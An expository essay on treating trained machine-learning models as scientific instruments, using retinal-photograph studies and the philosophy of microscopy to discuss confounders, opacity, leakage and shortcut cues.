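# Machine learning as a computational microscope for science: what learned models reveal and what they leave unexplained

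## What it means to use a learned model as a microscope

A learned model is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from hand-written rules. Such models can pick up regularities that no person had noticed, so some scientists use them as instruments, usually compared to microscopes. These scientists fit a model to measurements of proteins, patients or stars and examine what it has picked up, hoping to learn something about the proteins, patients or stars themselves.

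Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, give a simple example. Doctors have looked at retinas since the mid-1800s without finding a way to tell a man's from a woman's. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on photographs from 284,335 patients, and it predicted the sex of other patients with high accuracy. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) got a similar result with an off-the-shelf tool in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, and they state that the task has no clinical use. The result matters because it shows that the photographs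 contain a difference between men and women that specialists had missed.

### Fitting a model and testing it

A neural network is a long sequence of mathematical operations that turns an input, here the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, here a score for "male". The operations contain adjustable numbers called parameters, and Poplin and colleagues used a network with 22 million of them. The parameters start at random values, so the first predictions are useless. The fitting program then takes a photograph with a known answer, compares the prediction with that answer, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this through the whole collection until the errors are small, without anyone specifying which part of the retina matters.

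With 22 million adjustable numbers, a network can also reach small errors by storing quirks of the individual photographs, and it will then fail on any photograph outside the collection. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, which checks a model's predictions on data that played no part in fitting it. Poplin and colleagues set aside 12,026 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. They also kept back a small "tuning" set to decide when to stop fitting. Because that set influenced the final model, they could not also use it as the test.

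The network predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 on both held-out groups. This means that if you pick one man and one woman at random from the test patients, the network will give the man the higher "male" score about 97 times in 100. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Both of those groups came from the same two sources as the fitting data, which makes the test easier than it sounds. Korot and colleagues also ran a harder, external test on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital that had contributed no fitting data. Accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent on held-out UK Biobank photographs to 78.6 per cent. Most of the fall came from diseased eyes. Accuracy was still 85.4 per cent for eyes with a healthy fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, but only 69.4 per cent for eyes with a damaged one. Accuracy therefore depends on the population tested as well as the model, and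 a figure quoted without the population tells the reader little.

### Association, confounder and mechanism

A successful held-out test establishes an association, meaning that knowing one quantity helps to predict another. Two quantities can be associated without either affecting the other if a third factor, called a confounder, influences both.

In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 patients are young and 500 are old. Among the young, 10 per cent hear badly and 20 per cent have narrowed blood vessels in the retina. Among the old, the figures are 50 and 60 per cent. The two conditions are unrelated within each age group, so 10 of the 50 young patients who hear badly have narrowed vessels, as do 150 of the 250 old patients who hear badly. Together that is 160 out of 300, or 53 per cent. Among the 700 patients who hear well, 90 young and 150 old patients have narrowed vessels, or 34 per cent.

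Age affects both a patient's blood vessels and their hearing, so knowing the state of the vessels helps predict the hearing, even though neither affects the other. A network trained on retinal photographs could learn this association, and it would pass every held-out test on patients from the same population because the association is real. Held-out tests can detect memorisation, but they can't reveal that an association is due to a confounder such as age.

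A mechanism is the set of organised parts and activities that produce a phenomenon, so that changing them changes the phenomenon in a definite way. If a surgeon widened the vessels of the patients in the example, their hearing would stay the same. Damage to the sensory cells of the inner ear does change hearing, because those cells are part of its mechanism. Poplin and colleagues describe the traditional route to a medical discovery as observing an association and then designing experiments to test it. Their network was used for the first step, in images too varied for people to observe associations well, but the experiments still had to be done.

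### Three meanings of the metaphor

People mean at least three different things when they call a computer a microscope, and those who argue about whether the comparison is fair often confuse these meanings.

The older kind of "computational microscope" simulates molecules without machine learning. *Discovery Through the Computational Microscope* (Lee, Hsin and colleagues, 2009) used the phrase for programs that compute the motion of every atom in a protein. Such programs are attractive, according to the review *Biomolecular simulation*, because they can show molecular events at scales of space and time that experiments reach only with difficulty. In *Klaus Schulten Reflects on his 2015 National Lecture*, Schulten, a biophysicist who championed the idea, recalled sceptics telling him that a simulation could at best agree with experiment and never discover anything.

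This is also the main sense in Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. Drawing on the literature and on the stories of dozens of working scientists, they distinguish three roles that a computer can play in scientific understanding:

- a **computational microscope**, which supplies information that experiments cannot yet provide;
- a **resource of inspiration**, which surprises people into new ideas;
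- an **agent of understanding**, which itself generalises from observations and carries concepts over to new phenomena.

In the first two roles, microscope and inspiration, human scientists still have to turn the results into understanding. Krenn and colleagues found no example of the third, the agent of understanding. Their two examples of a microscope are both molecular simulations, one of which revealed unsuspected functions of the sugar chains on the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus. They classify the inspection of learned models as inspiration.

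Simulations should be distinguished from learned models because a simulation uses laws that scientists already accept to compute data that nobody has measured, while a learned model starts from measured data. If the learned model contains anything like a law, that law is spread over millions of parameters in a form no one chose.

Chris Olah, known for research on the inner workings of neural networks, has a different picture, which he calls "microscope AI". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how people would train a model to predict some body of data, inspect it to find out what it has learned, and act on that insight. Olah's motive was partly safety, since a microscope takes no actions of its own. Google Translate, for example, is useful because it returns translations, whereas the corresponding microscope would be an interface to all the knowledge about languages implicit in Google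 Translate.

Olah had earlier compared a network to a telescope in *Visualizing Representations* (2015). Watching how a telescope magnifies the sky teaches an observer about the telescope, including any scratch on its lens, but the remarkable part is what the observer learns about the stars. Olah holds that understanding a model must involve understanding its data.

The comparison needs care because a map of a network's internal activity can reflect either the data or the network itself, as two of the essay's examples show. Olah took a network that had learned to predict which words occur in a piece of text and used its internal activity to map English Wikipedia, placing articles with similar content close together. The map revealed a fact about Wikipedia: sport takes up a surprisingly large region, apparently because so many athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons have their own articles.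 Olah also mapped the internal activity of a network that translates English into French, and found that the first word of a sentence largely determined where the sentence landed. This seems to reflect how the network translates rather than anything about English. Olah made both maps in much the same way, and the pictures alone don't show which finding is about the data and which is about the network.

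The term's meaning has since settled. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define microscope AI as training a network to model a dataset, then using interpretability techniques (methods for working out what a network computes) to learn about the predictors it has found. Their examples include chess concepts that researchers extracted from the game-playing program AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters, and previously unknown features of cell shape that predict which proteins an immune cell makes. They add that most scientists cannot yet work this way because few people are skilled in machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied.

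In the loosest usage, any model that finds structure in data is a microscope. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads scientific work at Google DeepMind, calls artificial intelligence the latest instrument in the line of the telescope and the microscope. He writes that AlphaFold 2, the company's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, revealed what had always been present but "hidden from view". He compares GNoME, a model that proposed 2.2 million new materials, to a telescope scanning the sky.

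These are not microscopes in Olah's sense. Biologists use AlphaFold for its output, and hardly any of them look inside it; Krenn and colleagues call it an oracle. The output also consists of predictions, and Kohli himself notes that chemists must still make and test the most promising of GNoME's materials. This doesn't diminish the achievements, but "revealed" is too strong a word for a prediction that nobody has checked.

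What follows covers inspection and the loose usage of "microscope". It includes the loose usage because readers will meet it often and have to judge how much it means in each case. It leaves out simulation, which raises separate questions.

### The argument for the comparison

Put as premises, the case for using learned models this way runs as follows:

1. Large datasets hold regularities that people cannot see.
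2. Models fitted to those datasets capture some of the regularities.
3. Inspecting a fitted model can make a captured regularity visible to people.
4. A visible regularity is not yet a mechanism.

It follows that inspection can hand scientists new regularities, and that they need further evidence before they treat one as an explanation.

Premise 1 is hard to deny after the retina result, though "cannot see" is too strong for some cases. The ophthalmologists in Delavari and colleagues' study had lacked a hint about where to look, and they scored well above their earlier level once they were trained to recognise the newly found features. How far people lag behind is also easy to exaggerate. Korot and colleagues compare their network's AUC of 0.93 with the 0.78 of an earlier study that used features chosen by people, such as the angles between blood vessels. They attribute the difference to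 the human-chosen features, but the earlier study had only 111 images, while theirs had more than 170,000.

The word "some" matters in premise 2. The network of Poplin and colleagues predicted age to within 3.26 years on average in the UK Biobank test group, where guessing the average age for everyone would have missed by 7.06 years. For HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, its predictions accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation between patients. The retina may still hold more information about blood sugar than the network found. Korot and colleagues failed to predict age from UK Biobank photographs with their off-the-shelf tool, although such photographs evidently contain that information. A model's failure is therefore weak evidence that no regularity exists, even though success on held-out data is good evidence of one.

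Sharkey and colleagues make the bolder inference that a model which outperforms human-designed tools on a scientific problem probably represents something about the world that people don't know. This is plausible, but a model could also outperform them by weighting familiar cues better than people do, or by exploiting a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the available data but is unrelated to the phenomenon.

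The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least support. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues listed several cases in which researchers had found a scientific concept by examining a model's internals. One network, fitted to the positions of planets as seen from Earth, represented them in coordinates centred on the Sun. But all of the concepts were already known, as Krenn and colleagues point out, and the people who built the models knew what they hoped to find. The examples that Sharkey and colleagues collected three years later look better in this respect.

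Krenn has since come to doubt that opening up the model is the best way to learn what it knows. Krenn and Champion (2026) observe in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that people find out what someone else knows by asking, not by examining that person's neural circuits, and they would rather have systems that teach. In one of their cases, a search program produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than the existing ones. Physicists can recalculate the designs by hand, so nothing about them is hidden, but after half a year of study Krenn and collaborators still could not say why they work.

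### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. One way this happens is that evidence for a modest claim gets reported in the words of a stronger one. At least five claims are in play, here in rising order of strength, with the retina as the example:

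1. **There is a signal.** The photographs carry information about the patient's sex.
2. **It comes from the thing studied.** The information is in the eye, and not in, say, the way different clinics took their photographs.
3. **Scientists can say what it is.** Someone can describe the feature well enough for another person to find it in a new photograph.
4. **It is a cause.** The feature belongs to a chain of cause and effect. A hormone produces it, for instance, so that changing the level of the hormone would change the retina.
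5. **Scientists understand it.** They know the mechanism well enough to foresee, at least roughly, what would happen in cases nobody has measured.

The 0.97 reported by Poplin and colleagues is strong evidence that there is a signal, but by itself it is little evidence of which retinal feature carries the signal or what causes it. These questions need not be answered in that order. An experiment with a hormone might shift the network's predictions, and so point to a cause, before anyone could say which feature of the retina had changed.

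*Glyph* (2026) extracted concepts from a model of clinical data and examined those significantly associated with a later disease. It counted a concept as interpretable if its description passed a discrimination test with at least 75 per cent accuracy. Of the concepts drawn from radiology reports, 88.6 per cent passed, and 76.6 and 86.7 per cent of the interpretations held up at two outside sites. High figures were expected, since radiology reports already describe clinical findings in words. These results are evidence that people can say what the signal is, but the test was not designed to show whether any of the concepts picks out a cause of the later disease or only an early sign of it.

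## Why scientists trust microscopes, and whether the same reasons apply to learned models

Calling a learned model a microscope suggests that its findings deserve the trust biologists give to what they see through a microscope. Whether they deserve it depends on why biologists trust microscopes, which philosophers have debated for decades.

### How microscopists came to believe their instruments

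Early microscopes did not deserve much trust. Their lenses focused red and blue light at different points, which smeared the image. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow one in his laboratory. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were debating whether the globules they saw in living material were real, when in fact the instrument produced them.

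In *Microscopes*, a 1983 chapter that takes up the argument of his 1981 paper "Do We See Through a Microscope?", Hacking asks why scientists now trust microscopes when Bichat did not. Part of the answer is that microscopists interfere with what they look at. A biologist injecting fluid into a cell turns a large screw by hand and sees a tiny glass needle jerk through the cell wall. Seeing this makes it hard to doubt that the wall is where the image shows it.

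Agreement between unrelated instruments is also convincing. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer expected to prove that the instrument was creating them. He fixed slices of platelet to a metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with an electron microscope. He then stained them and looked again with a fluorescence microscope, which picks up light that the stain gives off, using the letters to find the same spots. The dots were in the same places in both sets of pictures, so Skaer knew he had been wrong. The two instruments use physical processes with almost nothing in common, and Hacking says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false dots.

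Microscopists can test an instrument on the grid because they already know the grid's structure. Its makers draw it large in ink, including the letters, then shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Every kind of microscope shows the letters they drew.

Trust in a microscope does not depend much on knowing how it works. Before Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how a microscope forms its image, people relied on a mistaken theory and still rightly believed much of what they saw. Hacking argues that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. He gives knowledge of the physics "a relatively small part" in convincing people of what they see, and puts more weight on biochemistry, which picks out the same structures by their chemical properties.

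### Van Fraassen's reply

Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, holds that accepting a theory means believing only its claims about things people can observe unaided. A person may reasonably suspend belief about anything that only instruments show. *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work* (Kusch, 2015) describes how van Fraassen answered Hacking. He argued that microscopists may have adjusted the second instrument until its pictures matched those of the first, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence. He also argued that the grid argument is circular, because part of the evidence that the shrinking preserved the letters comes from microscopes. He did not address interference in his 1985 reply.

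Van Fraassen later compared microscope images to rainbows, which he calls "public hallucinations" because anyone can photograph a rainbow, yet there is no object where it appears to be. An observer can compare a tree's reflection in water with the tree itself, but nobody can see the cell without the microscope. Marc Alspector-Kelly objected that eyesight also relies on assumptions about the path of light, and that electron microscopes are, according to science, about as reliable as eyes. Kusch thinks van Fraassen can accommodate this objection by treating that reliability as a regularity among observable things, such as the preparation on the slide and the picture on the screen. Van Fraassen claims only that it is coherent to suspend belief in what microscopes appear to show, not that believers are wrong.

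This agnosticism applies equally to every microscope, so it can't help a biologist decide which of two pictures to believe. The point about calibration can help, and it is a stronger objection to learned models than to microscopes.

### Acting on the specimen

Repeating the needle experiment with the network that Poplin and colleagues trained on retinal photographs would require changing an eye and checking whether the network's output changed as expected. It is far easier to change the photograph, such as by blurring the blood vessels. This shows what the network responds to, but it doesn't show what would happen to a living retina, because editing the photograph leaves the eye unchanged, just as retouching a micrograph leaves the cell unchanged. Many datasets also consist of old records, so the specimen is no longer available.

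It is not even obvious what the specimen is for a learned model. For Hacking, a good micrograph is a map of one specimen that preserves the spatial relations among its parts. The retina network summarises photographs from many patients, and a summary can be accurate without describing any one of them. For example, if half the cells in a dish carry two copies of a gene and half carry four, the average is three, but no cell has three copies.

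Some philosophers doubt that networks represent anything in the world. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes the worry that individual parameters may have no meaning, in which case scientists could not use them to draw conclusions about the phenomenon. Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that networks do represent their targets, but as highly idealised models. Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, likens them to toy models, which can teach scientists something even though they barely resemble their targets. If either is right, a network can be informative, but scientists should not assume that its internal structure matches that of the phenomenon.

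### When two networks agree

Researchers often train several networks and are reassured when they all find the same pattern. But two networks trained on one dataset are not independent in the way Skaer's microscopes were, because they share the same photographs and labels, usually the same camera, and often much of their design.

Suppose researchers use two microscopes with unrelated physics to check 10,000 candidate patterns, all of them false. If each microscope shows 500 of the patterns at random, the second will show about one in twenty of the 500 that the first showed, so both will show only about 25 of the same patterns.

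Two networks trained on one dataset also show 500 false patterns each. But 400 of these are quirks of the dataset that any network fitted to it will pick up, and the other 100 come from each network's random starting numbers. Comparing the two networks eliminates nearly all of the 100 but none of the 400, so they agree on about 401 false patterns, and the total would not fall below 400 even with ten networks.

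Researchers have to measure how large the shared part is in a real case. But van Fraassen's worry applies even if nobody adjusted one network to match the other, because training both on the same data calibrated them to each other.

### A lens shaped by the specimen

Hacking notes that whatever theory microscopy uses is "entirely independent of the cells or crystals being studied". A microscope's optics would be the same if the slide held something else. A network's design is similarly fixed in advance, and engineers know it well, but the parameters that determine what the network responds to are learned from the same data it is used to study. If a quirk runs through all of that data, a held-out test drawn from the same collection will not expose it.

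Single-cell biology has a modern counterpart to the globules. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, and programs such as t-SNE and UMAP compress the measurements into a flat plot in which similar cells should lie close together. Some distortion is unavoidable, because thousands of cells can all be equally far from one another in a space of thousands of dimensions, but at most three points can be on a flat plot. Any flat plot of such cells must therefore place some closer together than others.

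Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, recounts how the computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the method on a simple shape they already knew. Like the lettered grid for a microscope, this test checks whether an instrument reproduces a known structure. The method failed, because the shape was unrecognisable in the resulting plot, which also contained groupings absent from the original. With real cells, a biologist could have mistaken those groupings for cell types.

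### Opacity and control

Biologists who don't know optics can still trust a microscope, because an optical engineer can explain why it shows a given line. This reason often doesn't apply to a network, because even the people who built it often can't say why it gave a particular answer. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* traces this partly to the absence of explicit physical quantities. A conventional statistical model has a term for, say, temperature, whereas a network has only many automatically adjusted weights.

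*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) reconstructs the best-known account of the problem, by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person at a given time if the kind of creature they are prevents them from knowing all the steps that matter to its result. Opacity therefore depends on the knower, and a being with a larger memory might find the same computation transparent.

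Humphreys adds that the representations in neural networks are themselves opaque. A single feature is spread over many units, and each unit helps represent many features. Some of these features may correspond to real aspects of the world for which people have no concepts. Scientists have long used instruments to extend their senses, but they could translate the results into their own terms. When they can't, Humphreys thinks, computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", and science may start to go beyond human abilities.

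Ratti thinks this is overstated and proposes asking how much *epistemic control* scientists keep. Control has two parts, and both come in degrees. *Tracking* means that a method is held to the standards of its field, and *tracing* means that someone can follow how the method produced its result. A biologist copying DNA has both, because each step of the procedure has an accepted benchmark and an accepted explanation.

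Ratti argues that networks weaken control, but only for some purposes. A cancer biologist looking for a mechanism has to match the parts of the model to genes, proteins and the relations between them, which is hopeless with a large network. A colleague who only wants to sort tumours into types can check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements, whatever happens inside the network. People also make most of the decisions around a network, such as which data to use and whether missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm.

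Ratti's answer works for the colleague who sorts tumours. It is less reassuring for anyone using a model as a microscope to learn about the tumour, because he concedes that control is lost when models are used for that purpose. He also sees a risk that the tools will change a field's aims, because biologists whose best instruments only classify may gradually turn to questions of classification.

Deep learning models resemble instruments in some ways and human experts in others, but Duede (2022) argues that the usual reasons for relying on either do not apply to them. How much this matters depends on what scientists do with the output. A chemist can use a network to choose which compounds to test without trusting it much, because the tests will check its predictions, but needs to trust it a great deal to report its output as a measurement.

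### Sullivan on the link between model and world

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

Her first example is a simulation, not a neural network. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were its own kind. The board ended up segregated, which shows how mild preferences could divide a city. Finding out whether they did divide any actual city requires evidence about why people move, not more knowledge of how a computer runs the simulation. Some limited evidence about people's reasons for moving arrived two decades later.

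Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that the look of a mole is a sign of cancer, so the link is strong.
- One, called Deep Patient, used the records of some 700,000 patients to predict 78 conditions. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little. Sullivan infers that the network was partly following doctors' decisions to order tests.
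- One guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each man, it could tell which of two men was gay 91 per cent of the time. The researchers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network was also using grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

The three differ in how much they teach, and Sullivan puts this down to the link, since the opacity is the same.

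Critics have replied that the comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but can't also show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity didn't vary between the cases compared.

They also reject one of Sullivan's analogies, in which a climate model may compute factorials (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120) by either of two procedures and climate researchers don't need to know which. They object that a factorial has a short definition, while no such description exists for what a trained network computes. Listing the network's output for every input is also impossible, because even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels allow 2<sup>784</sup> possible inputs, or about 10<sup>236</sup>.

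Their main objection is that the two problems can't be separated. A network may predict well for the wrong reasons, and scientists need to know which features it uses to rule this out. So knowledge of the model is part of the evidence for the link.

Sullivan has not answered these critics directly, but *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (Sullivan 2022), a reply to two others, partly addresses their objections. She accepts that scientists may need to know some things about how a model works to reduce link uncertainty, and that what they need to know varies with the case. She still thinks that reducing it depends mostly on independent evidence and comparison with other models, rather than on knowledge of the model's workings.

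Her example is a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, but it existed because of the treatment hospitals were already giving those patients. A list of the features the network used would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but understanding why required knowledge of hospital care.

Each side seems right about a different task. Outside evidence, such as a hormone experiment, can connect a network's output to the world even if no one knows how the network works internally. But to say which feature of the photographs carries the signal, scientists have to find out what the network uses, and the network is of limited use as a microscope if they can't. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* has since returned to the dispute, starting from a definition of explanatory understanding and examining when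 a network can provide it.

### Are learned models free of theory?

Andrews argues that no learned model is free of theory. Enthusiasts sometimes give the supposed absence of theory as another reason to trust these models, since the results would then depend only on the data and not on what scientists already believe. Several philosophers also assume that the models lack theory, but conclude that they therefore can't explain anything.

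A learned model's predictions about unseen cases depend on assumptions as well as data. Suppose three yes-or-no measurements determine whether a cell is diseased, and a biologist has seen seven of the eight possible combinations. Two rules can fit all seven equally well but disagree about whether the eighth is diseased, and the data give no reason to prefer either. To choose between them, the biologist has to assume something, perhaps that similar cells tend to have the same diagnosis. The "no free lunch" theorems show more generally that, averaged over all possible worlds, no learning method does better than any other on cases it has not seen. If a method works in our world, it is because its assumptions suit our world.

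In practice, researchers also decide what to measure and how to label it, then choose a network design and a definition of error. In AlphaFold 2, biology informs each of these choices. The program receives sets of related sequences from many species, because two positions in a protein that tend to change together in evolution often touch in the folded molecule. During training, its definition of error penalises chemical bonds with impossible geometry. Andrews contrasts this success with the single-cell plots, which users valued because they were supposedly free of human assumptions.

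One success and one failure do not prove that attention to theory made the difference. Andrews also uses "theory" broadly, to mean any prior conception of the subject, and it would be astonishing if a model had no theory in that sense. But a model can work without a hypothesis about the answer, even if it depends on theory everywhere else. The retina network, for example, needed labels for sex but no hypothesis about where the difference between the sexes lay.

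Hacking argued that we can trust microscopes partly because their optics doesn't depend on theories about the specimen. A learned model can lack this independence. If doctors assign the training labels by applying a theory of a disease, a network that reproduces those labels can't count as separate evidence for the theory.

### What to ask of a learned model

The comparison with microscopes suggests some tests that a researcher can run and a reader can ask about.

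The easiest check is to test the procedure on a known pattern, as microscopists do with a grid. Before trusting a pattern in real data, researchers can plant a known one in artificial data and see whether the whole procedure, including the final plot or heat map, recovers it. They can also run the procedure on data that contain no pattern. If it still produces convincing clusters, the clusters in the real data are weak evidence of structure.

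When a second model confirms the first, it helps to list everything the two share, because both could be wrong for the same reason. Korot and colleagues' external test guards against the quirks of a single collection of retinal photographs, but it could not expose a distortion common to all such photographs. A scanner that measures the thickness of the retina's layers would be closer to Skaer's second microscope.

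Scientists who use learned models can look for support from fields that use neither the model nor its data, as microscopists looked to biochemistry. Hacking mentions a 1947 cover of *Life* magazine that announced the first photograph of a gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later remarked that the title made no sense at the time, because nobody knew enough about genes to say what the picture showed. A heat map over a retina is similarly hard to interpret until anatomists can say what tissue lies under the bright patch and why it might differ between men and women.

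Finally, where possible and ethical, researchers should change the specimen itself, not just its image, and predict beforehand how this will affect the model's output. For the retina, they could photograph the same people before and after a hormone treatment those people would receive anyway.

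## Checking that the signal is real and comes from the thing being studied

A pattern in a model's predictions may result from chance in the sample or from a faulty test. It may also be real but come from something other than the object of study, such as the camera. It makes sense to check for these problems in that order, because the source of a signal matters only if the signal is real.

### Chance

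Suppose biologists measure 20,000 features of tumour cells and test each one for an association with patients' survival. 100 of the features have a real association, but the biologists don't know this. They test at the 5 per cent level, so a feature with no association has a 5 per cent chance of passing. Their sample gives the tests 80 per cent power, so a feature with a real association has an 80 per cent chance of passing.

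On average, 80 of the 100 real features pass, and so do 995 of the other 19,900. All 1,075 findings count as statistically significant, but only 80 of them, about 7 per cent, are real. The share is this low because real features are so rare among the candidates. If half of the 20,000 were real, the same tests would return 8,000 real features and 500 false ones.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. A feature then passes only if an unrelated feature would do as well at most once in 400,000 tries, and about 19 studies in 20 will contain no false findings. But if the 100 real associations are equally strong, only about three of them pass. A less strict correction limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among all findings. With the limit at 10 per cent, the biologists would get about 13 features,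 about 12 of them real.

They could instead take the 1,075 features that passed and test them again on a fresh sample of the same size. About 64 of the 80 real ones would pass again, but only about 50 of the 995 false ones, so 56 per cent of the features that passed twice would be real. A third sample would leave about 51 real features and two or three false ones. Pooling all three samples and applying the Bonferroni correction would deal with chance slightly better, keeping about 56 real features. But a fresh sample can come from another laboratory, and so catch errors that aren't due to chance.

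Fitting a neural network involves searching an enormous number of possible patterns without listing them, so researchers have no count to use when correcting for multiple comparisons. A held-out test avoids this problem by testing one finished model once, but the protection is lost if researchers try fifty models on the same held-out patients and report the best. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* warns that networks can find patterns even in random numbers. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the answers the model is trained to predict among the patients, rerunning the whole procedure and seeing how good the result looks.

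Small test sets are another weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, re-examined 12 papers that used models to predict civil wars. Nine compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty. One test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the model's AUC of 0.85 on it had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

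In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared the performance of 117 chest X-ray models across patient groups. Testing 117 models at the 5 per cent level would produce about six false findings by chance, so they corrected for the number of models. They also counted each patient, rather than each image, as one observation, because X-rays of the same person are not independent.

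Some methods look for groups in data without being given right answers to predict. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, point out that for many of these methods nobody has worked out what results to expect from data with no structure, so there is no baseline for judging a finding. They recommend setting test data aside before doing anything else, then repeating the analysis with different methods, settings and ways of cleaning the data, and trusting the patterns that persist. This eliminates patterns that depend on an arbitrary choice by the analyst, but not those caused by quirks of the data.

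All of this assumes that the data are measurements. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) reports the computational biologist Thomas Burger's warning about programs that fill gaps in experimental results or process raw signals. Such a program can insert a plausible pattern into the data before anyone runs a test. If researchers process the fresh sample with the same program, the pattern may well reappear.

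### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the answer slips into a model's inputs or its test set, so that the model scores better than it would on new cases. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight forms:

| Form | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers test the model on the data they fitted it to. |
| Joint preparation | They fill in missing values, or copy rare cases to balance the data, before they split off the test set. |
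| Joint feature selection | They use all the data, including the test set, to choose the model's inputs. |
| Duplicates | The same record sits in both the fitting data and the test set. |
| Illegitimate inputs | An input gives away the answer, as when a model that predicts high blood pressure receives a list of blood-pressure drugs. |
| Wrong order in time | A model meant to forecast the future faces test cases that are older than its fitting data. |
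| Dependence | Images of one patient, or proteins of one family, fall on both sides of the split. |
| Biased test sample | The test set omits hard cases, such as borderline cases of autism. |

Researchers can easily do joint feature selection without noticing. Suppose none of the 20,000 tumour features is related to survival, but about 1,000 pass the test by chance. If the biologists run that test on all their patients and only then set some aside, data from the held-out patients will already have influenced which features were chosen. A model built on those features will seem to predict survival in the held-out patients, but it would fail on new patients.

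A newer version of the problem arises when researchers start from a large network that someone else has already trained on a huge collection of images, as many now do. Lotfinia and colleagues looked up the training images of one such network, RAD-DINO, and found 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images among them. They could find this overlap only because RAD-DINO's makers had published a list of the training images. The makers had trained the network without the diagnoses, so the diagnoses had not leaked. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated part of their analysis without RAD-DINO and another network that had a similar problem.

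Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update in May 2024. The rates vary widely. One review of legal prediction found errors in 156 of 171 papers, and one in software engineering found them in 11 of 58.

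AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the total is a vast underestimate. That is plausible, since the list covers only work that somebody has checked. For the same reason, the list can't show how common leakage is across science. The definition of leakage is also broad, covering mistakes as different as a biased test sample and a duplicate record.

Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four of the 12 papers on civil wars they examined, the same four that had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method that is decades old. When the researchers corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three cases, and in the fourth it shrank from an AUC difference of 0.14 to 0.01. Such an advantage often persuades scientists that a model contains something worth looking for, but here almost all of it came from the errors.

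### Shortcuts and the two hospitals

A result can pass both checks and still come from a shortcut, such as a cue in an image that reveals which hospital took it.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute images of 1,000 patients to a study. 400 patients are ill at hospital A and 50 at hospital B. A model detects only which hospital took each image, so it gives every patient from A the same high score and every patient from B the same low score.

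The model's AUC is the share of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in which it ranks the ill patient higher, with ties counted as half. The 450 ill and 1,550 healthy patients make 697,500 pairs. In 380,000 of them, the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 287,500, both patients come from the same hospital and tie. Adding half of the ties to the correct pairs gives 523,750, or 75 per cent of all pairs.

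The model therefore has an AUC of 0.75 without any information about the disease. It gives all patients in the same hospital the same score, so its AUC within either hospital is 0.5, the same as guessing. A held-out test on other patients from the same two hospitals would not reveal that the model only distinguishes the hospitals.

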